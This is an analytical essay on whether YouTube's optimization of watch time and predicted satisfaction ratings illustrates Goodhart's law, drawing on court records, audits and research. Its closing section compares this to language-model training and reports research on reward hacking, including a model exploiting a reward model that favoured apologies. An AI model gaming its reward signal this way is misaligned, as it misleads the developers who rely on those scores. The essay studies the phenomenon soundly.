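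The same presentation, *Double Rainbow*, which employees began writing in 2018, says that YouTube "is designed around increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention." The employees were setting out a plan for digital wellbeing, so they had reason to describe the existing product critically. The presentation is good evidence of what some employees believed, but it doesn't show how the ranker weighted its signals.

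Three years later, YouTube apparently still had no agreed measure of wellbeing. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) quotes a comment on slides from September 2021: "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" Goodrow publicly defined valued watch time that same month. The comment doesn't contradict his definition, since YouTube could ask whether people valued a video without asking whether YouTube was good for them. The comment is also from only one person, who put a question mark after the answer, and the slides were about autoplay and reminders to stop watching.

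A later draft about teenagers' wellbeing, which the Tech Oversight Project dates to August 2024, supports the commenter. It says, "We don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'," and adds that the question had not been examined deeply. At trial, Goodrow cited break prompts as part of YouTube's response to lost sleep.

YouTube did make some changes that probably reduced watch time. When it introduced autoplay in 2015, it turned the feature on by default because it expected this to increase viewing, and autoplay soon accounted for 16 percent of watch time on desktop. In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The districts' lawyers object in the Lieff Cabraser brief that this protects only teenagers who log in and have given their real age.

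YouTube also changed the recommendations themselves. In 2021 outside experts warned the company that some kinds of video, such as those that invite teenagers to compare their bodies with other people's, could do harm when seen repeatedly, even if a single video might not. YouTube found that someone watching a video with a high degree of social comparison had a 45 percent chance of getting two similar suggestions beside it. The experts considered three or more in a session too many. In 2022 YouTube presented Project VIBE, which used a classifier to identify such videos and spread them out. It applied first to suggestions beside a video and reached Shorts in late 2023, again only for logged-in users who had declared that they were teenagers.

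VIBE suggests that YouTube did not rely on satisfaction ratings to catch this problem, and ratings of single videos are poorly suited to that. Its effect on teenagers is unknown. YouTube's then head of mental health thought an A/B test would probably be unethical, because it would leave some teenagers exposed to a risk the company suspected. The lawyers say there is no evidence that YouTube ever ran one.

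### Testing the recommender from outside

Court records contain what employees wrote about the system, whereas an audit can examine what it recommends. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran two of the largest audits of YouTube. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they wished they hadn't watched. Between July 2020 and May 2021, Mozilla received 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

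Recommendations had led to 71 percent of the reported videos, but that figure means little alone because recommendations account for much of what people watch on YouTube. A better comparison is that volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report a video that YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. Even this doesn't show that the recommender was pursuing the wrong goal, since people who search already know what they want and would probably regret fewer videos under any recommender. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project about regret, and may not resemble other viewers.

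YouTube responded that its system used survey responses about what viewers wanted to watch, and that it had made more than 30 changes in the previous year to reduce recommendations of harmful videos. Mozilla had no comparable reports from before YouTube introduced surveys, so its study can't show whether regret became more or less common afterward.

For its second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla gave 22,722 volunteers an extension with a button to reject a recommendation and randomly assigned them to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, chose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel," or removed a video from the viewer's watch history. In a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then used a model to judge how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

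| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---:|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla's test used random assignment, so it is much stronger evidence than the regret reports. It shows that telling YouTube about a bad recommendation had some effect, though the effect was small for the two mildest controls. The results are also relevant to YouTube's decision to rely partly on "Not interested" instead of dislikes on Shorts, since "Not interested" did no better than dislikes in the test.

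A YouTube spokesperson said that Mozilla had not considered how the system works, and that the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable point about Mozilla's measure, since a person who rejects one news clip may still want news, and Mozilla would have counted another clip on the subject as a failure.

Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They created simulated users that watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. Neither the viewing nor the feedback had much effect on the suggestions shown beside a video.

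The simulated users had short, artificial histories and pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers had real histories and used it when they chose to. The control may therefore work well for someone persistent but poorly for most people. Many never try it, and in a survey of 300 American adults that accompanied the experiment, 44 percent did not know that "Not interested" existed.

None of these studies tested the satisfaction surveys. YouTube decides who receives them, so outsiders can't easily assign people to give one video five stars and another two and then compare the recommendations that follow. Outsiders also can't infer the recommender's objective from how the buttons work. A recommender built only to maximize watch time would still learn from "Not interested" if people who press it tend to leave when they see more of the same, while one built to maximize satisfaction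 might give the button little weight if survey answers predicted satisfaction better. Telling the two objectives apart would require showing recommendations trained on each to similar groups of viewers, and only YouTube can run that experiment on its site.

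## Whether the case illustrates Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and the public evidence about YouTube is much better for some than for others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. By that definition, the case qualifies only if YouTube's pursuit of watch time made it a worse guide to satisfaction than it already was.

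### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, needs only a proxy with some random error. If a score is true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring items tend to have both high quality and noise that raised their scores, so they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. Clicks, watch time and predicted star ratings must all have this problem to some degree.

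How much Goodhart's law matters here depends on how large the errors in the metric can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, but if extreme errors are common enough, higher scores among the top items can go with lower true value. Watch time might have such errors, for instance when someone falls asleep and videos play all night, but YouTube hasn't published the data needed to check.

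Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Someone who watches for an hour probably enjoys YouTube more than someone who leaves after a minute, but someone who watches for a fifth hour may just be unable to sleep. The worries of YouTube's own staff about habitual heavy use fit this pattern. Nobody outside the company can check whether ratings fall as viewing time increases, so this failure remains a conjecture.

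In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure without raising what it was meant to measure, as when a teacher changes a student's grades. Autoplay is a plausible example, because it adds watch time without anyone choosing another video. But the public record doesn't show whether viewers valued those minutes less than other watch time.

The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. YouTube's use of clicks failed in much the same way. *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* (Ribes, 2020) describes the "Reply Girls," who from November 2011 posted about five short videos a day, with sexualized thumbnails, as responses to very popular videos. Viewers disliked the videos, left early and complained in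 the comments, but the system counted the visits and even the angry comments in the videos' favor. YouTube labeled them spam in February 2012 and announced its move to watch time the next month. In this case, public evidence shows both the gaming and the viewers' displeasure.

Satisfaction surveys should be harder to game than watch time. Platforms usually send them to a small random sample of users (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*), so an uploader can't easily arrange for favorable viewers to be surveyed. The surveys are more exposed to the other mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Such predictions can still improve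 a ranking across millions of viewings, but the videos with the highest predicted ratings will often disappoint viewers.

### Creators who made longer videos

Creators began adjusting to watch time almost at once. In August 2012, YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* reported that some were making longer videos to collect more minutes, while others were making shorter ones so that viewers would finish a larger share. The company told both groups that this might not work, because YouTube was optimizing for how much a video contributed to the whole viewing session, and viewers may abandon a sketch that drags on.

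Many creators still came to believe that YouTube's algorithm favored longer videos. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko describes lengthening his videos from six or seven minutes to 12 to 16. A manager at Whistle Sports, a video network, says the company is "trying to generate watch time because we know that's favorable to YouTube."

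Longer videos are the usual example of adversarial Goodhart at YouTube, but creators would have had a reason to make them even if the recommender had ignored watch time. Videos longer than ten minutes could carry ads in the middle, and ETCentric's *YouTube Creators Increasing Revenue with Longer Videos* (2019) reports that one creator, Shelby Church, earned three times as much from them as from shorter ones. The longer videos weren't necessarily worse, either. Ko said viewers stayed with them better because there was time for more jokes.

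The recommender did lead people to longer videos. Tubefilter (2018) reported that when researchers followed chains of recommendations, the average video length rose from 9 minutes 31 seconds at the start to 14 minutes 50 seconds after five videos. Average views also rose, from 8 million to more than 40 million, so some of the extra length may reflect a shift to more popular videos. YouTube was also using surveys by then, so it is hard to blame watch time alone.

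Ribes studied 3,376 videos from 25 animation channels to see whether rewarding watch time affected what people made. Hand-made animation is slow to produce and usually short, so a recommender that rewards watch time disadvantages it. The channels published 28 videos in 2011 and 229 in 2012, and Ribes argues that animators turned to quicker formats, such as films made with video-game graphics, tutorials and question-and-answer videos. The timing fits this explanation, but only three of the channels were publishing in 2011 and seven in 2012, so one or two prolific newcomers could account for much of the rise. Ribes also chose the channels from a 2019 ranking, which would have missed animators who gave up.

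Long videos have kept spreading since YouTube adopted surveys. TVREV's *How YouTube Creators Are Using Longer Videos To Compete With TV* reports that American creators uploaded 6.6 million videos of at least 20 minutes in the first quarter of 2026, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Like watch time, valued watch time would encourage this, since a creator who stretches a video gains minutes as long as viewers still give it four stars. More viewing on televisions is another likely reason.

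Creators clearly responded to the proxy, but there is no evidence that a minute of watch time came to represent less satisfaction as a result. YouTube could look for such evidence by comparing star ratings for videos of similar length over the years, but it has published no such comparison.

### YouTube as a case study

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) use YouTube to illustrate the dangers of optimizing any metric. They say the company treated hours watched as a proxy for happiness, and they quote its 2012 post accurately. They also cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who argued that optimizing for hours watched favored conspiracy theories, because people who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. This mechanism is plausible, but Chaslot's argument doesn't show how often it happened.

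Their later examples are weaker evidence against watch time. They blame short-term incentives for the promotion of flat-earth theories and white supremacy, but the work they cite is from 2018 and 2019, when YouTube says it was already using surveys, likes and dislikes. Viewers' own choices also played a part. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

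In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) argue more cautiously that, for recommenders in general, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction, which is harder to measure. This describes YouTube's position after 2012 well, as long as increased addiction is treated only as a possibility. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) add that critics who reject engagement still have to say what a recommender should optimize instead. Viewers' wishes don't always settle that question. If someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, respecting the request may conflict with protecting the person's health.

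*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) makes the most precise argument. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host means well but has mistaken the guest's behavior for a preference.

In their model each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site, and its view of the visit is the one that counts. But the impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next video before the reflective self can leave. Let *v* be the average value of a video while the reflective self is still interested, and *W* the value of spending the same time on something else. After each video, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*, and the impulsive self insists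 on another with probability *p*. The expected number of videos watched, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, for someone who visits are:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants. The second covers those watched purely on impulse, which lengthen the visit but leave the user worse off by *W* each. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and the reflective self wants ten videos on average, so *q* is 0.9.

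| Content | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No impulsive viewing (*p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds real interest longer (*q* ≈ 0.93, *p* = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| Encourages impulsive viewing (*p* = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Encourages it slightly more (*p* ≈ 0.83) | 15 | 0 |

Visits of 14 videos can mean that users are better off than before or much worse off, and a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform keeps making its content more tempting, engagement peaks when the user's net benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point the user quits. In a more realistic version of the model, where more tempting videos are also somewhat better, engagement and benefit can rise together at first before they diverge.

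The model fits YouTube's 2012 recommender, since YouTube said it was trying to lengthen whole sessions. It fits the later recommender less well, because the platform in the basic model never asks users anything. The model contains no estimate of *p* for YouTube's viewers, so it explains how watch time could fail without showing that it did. It also shows a weakness in judging value by whether people come back, as YouTube now partly does. Users in the model keep returning while their benefit falls from 5 to 1, so tracking return visits would miss the decline and detect only their final departure.

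### What a star rating leaves out

Surveys give YouTube some of the information that the platform in this model lacks, but four stars can be a low standard. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said it was hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube seems to have had this problem, because one of its 2018 surveys offered the choices "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding." If viewers give nearly everything four or five stars, valued watch time is almost the same as watch time.

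Each rating also covers only one video, while the regret may be about the whole evening. Someone could honestly give four stars to each of ten videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the third. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is like measuring the quality of each chip but not how many the guest wanted to eat.

Surveys can also ask broader questions. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day, and a 2023 survey asked whether their home page had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of a month's use and asking how well it matches their goals. Such answers are hard to train on because they don't show which recommendation was at fault. They also change little in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift measures such as general wellbeing by less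 than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. YouTube hasn't said whether it uses broader surveys to train its recommender.

A survey about a watched video also can't reveal what the viewer would have preferred to see. A person who sees only decent cooking videos may rate them all highly without learning that YouTube has excellent chemistry lectures. The satisfaction model has to use other people's answers to predict how that person would rate the lectures.

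Finally, a viewer can be very satisfied with a falsehood, as in Goodrow's flat-earth example. YouTube has human evaluators judge whether such videos are inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and experts such as doctors advise on medical subjects. YouTube trains a classifier on these judgments and applies it across the site, and the recommender demotes any video classified as "borderline," meaning close to breaking YouTube's rules.

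YouTube began these demotions in 2019 and reported that US viewers spent 70 percent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This shows that the demotions worked as designed, but not how much of the earlier viewing came from optimizing watch time. Goodrow denied that such videos were unusually engaging, writing that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than those saying the Earth is round.

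In an earlier experiment, in 2015, YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid-style videos. Goodrow reported that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on Goodrow's account in Doerr's book, add that it was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. Platforms often test changes for only one or two weeks, and a test of that length might have led YouTube to reject this one. The result is good evidence that short-term watch time was a bad proxy even for long-term watch time, though it also suggests that long-term watch time was less at odds with quality than critics assume.

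### Whether several signals can check one another

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, because it is harder to game them all at once. YouTube can reply that it already does this. A misleading thumbnail may win clicks but lose watch time, and a tedious video may win watch time but get poor ratings. But they also advise against combining the metrics into a single score, and a ranker has to do something like that to put videos in order.

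Cunningham and colleagues give the best evidence that combining measures helps. Their paper came out of a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In a 15-day Facebook test, adding predicted answers to the question of whether a political post was "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. Several platforms also said that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, and the platforms had an interest in saying so.

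Adding signals helps only if their errors differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about the models that score language-model answers, since using several of them does not guarantee different errors. On YouTube, clicks, watch time, likes and star ratings all come from the same viewer. Someone persuaded by a flat-earth video may click on it, finish it, like it and give it five stars, so all four signals would be wrong in the same way. The human evaluators are a better check because they don't share the viewer's belief, although YouTube writes the guidelines they follow.

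### A test of stated preferences on Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested directly whether people want the posts an engagement-based ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

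Readers said they wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. The algorithm also chose posts that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's experiments had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site, so ranking that increased time spent also selected political posts that readers said they wanted less.

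The researchers then reranked each person's roughly 20 posts by their answers and kept the top ten. These posts were less angry and less partisan, mostly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people said they wanted therefore reduced anger and partisanship but may have worsened echo chambers. YouTube's surveys would have a similar effect if flat-earth viewers reported being satisfied with flat-earth videos.

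The result may not carry over to YouTube. Twitter's ranking relied on behavior such as replies and reposts, while YouTube's had included surveys for years. Participants judged short posts that took a few seconds each to read, and said whether they wanted more of the same. YouTube's viewers rate videos after watching for minutes or hours, and mostly come for music and entertainment, whereas the clearest gap on Twitter concerned politics. The researchers also had only 20 posts per person to rerank and studied a single moment, so creators had no chance to respond.

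### The comparison with training language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have few human ratings to work with. People judge a limited number of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. YouTube's satisfaction model has the same role as the reward model, because the recommender and the language model are both optimized for predictions of what people would say.

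*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model may predict ratings accurately for the kinds of answers people have rated but poorly for the different kinds that training then produces. YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers held out from training, and this check has the same limit because those answers concern videos that existing recommenders chose, and a new recommender may choose others.

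Researchers have observed this failure in language models. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score came from checklists of what a good answer should contain. A more trusted score on different questions peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward answers containing apologies, a flaw the language model could exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

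A recommender has less freedom than a language model to exploit such errors, because it must choose from videos that someone has uploaded, whereas a language model can write an answer unlike anything people have rated. On YouTube, creators do some of the searching for weaknesses, and they work more slowly and can't see the satisfaction model's scores. YouTube also keeps collecting survey answers about its current recommendations, so it can correct the model as conditions change, while developers often leave a reward model fixed during a training run.

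The language-model researchers could see the peak because they had a second, more trusted score. YouTube has no such score for satisfaction and has to rely on signals such as likes and dismissals, which are themselves proxies. In Google's month-long test, those signals improved along with the predicted ratings, which is some evidence that the new recommender had not passed its peak, at least under the modest optimization the engineers tried.
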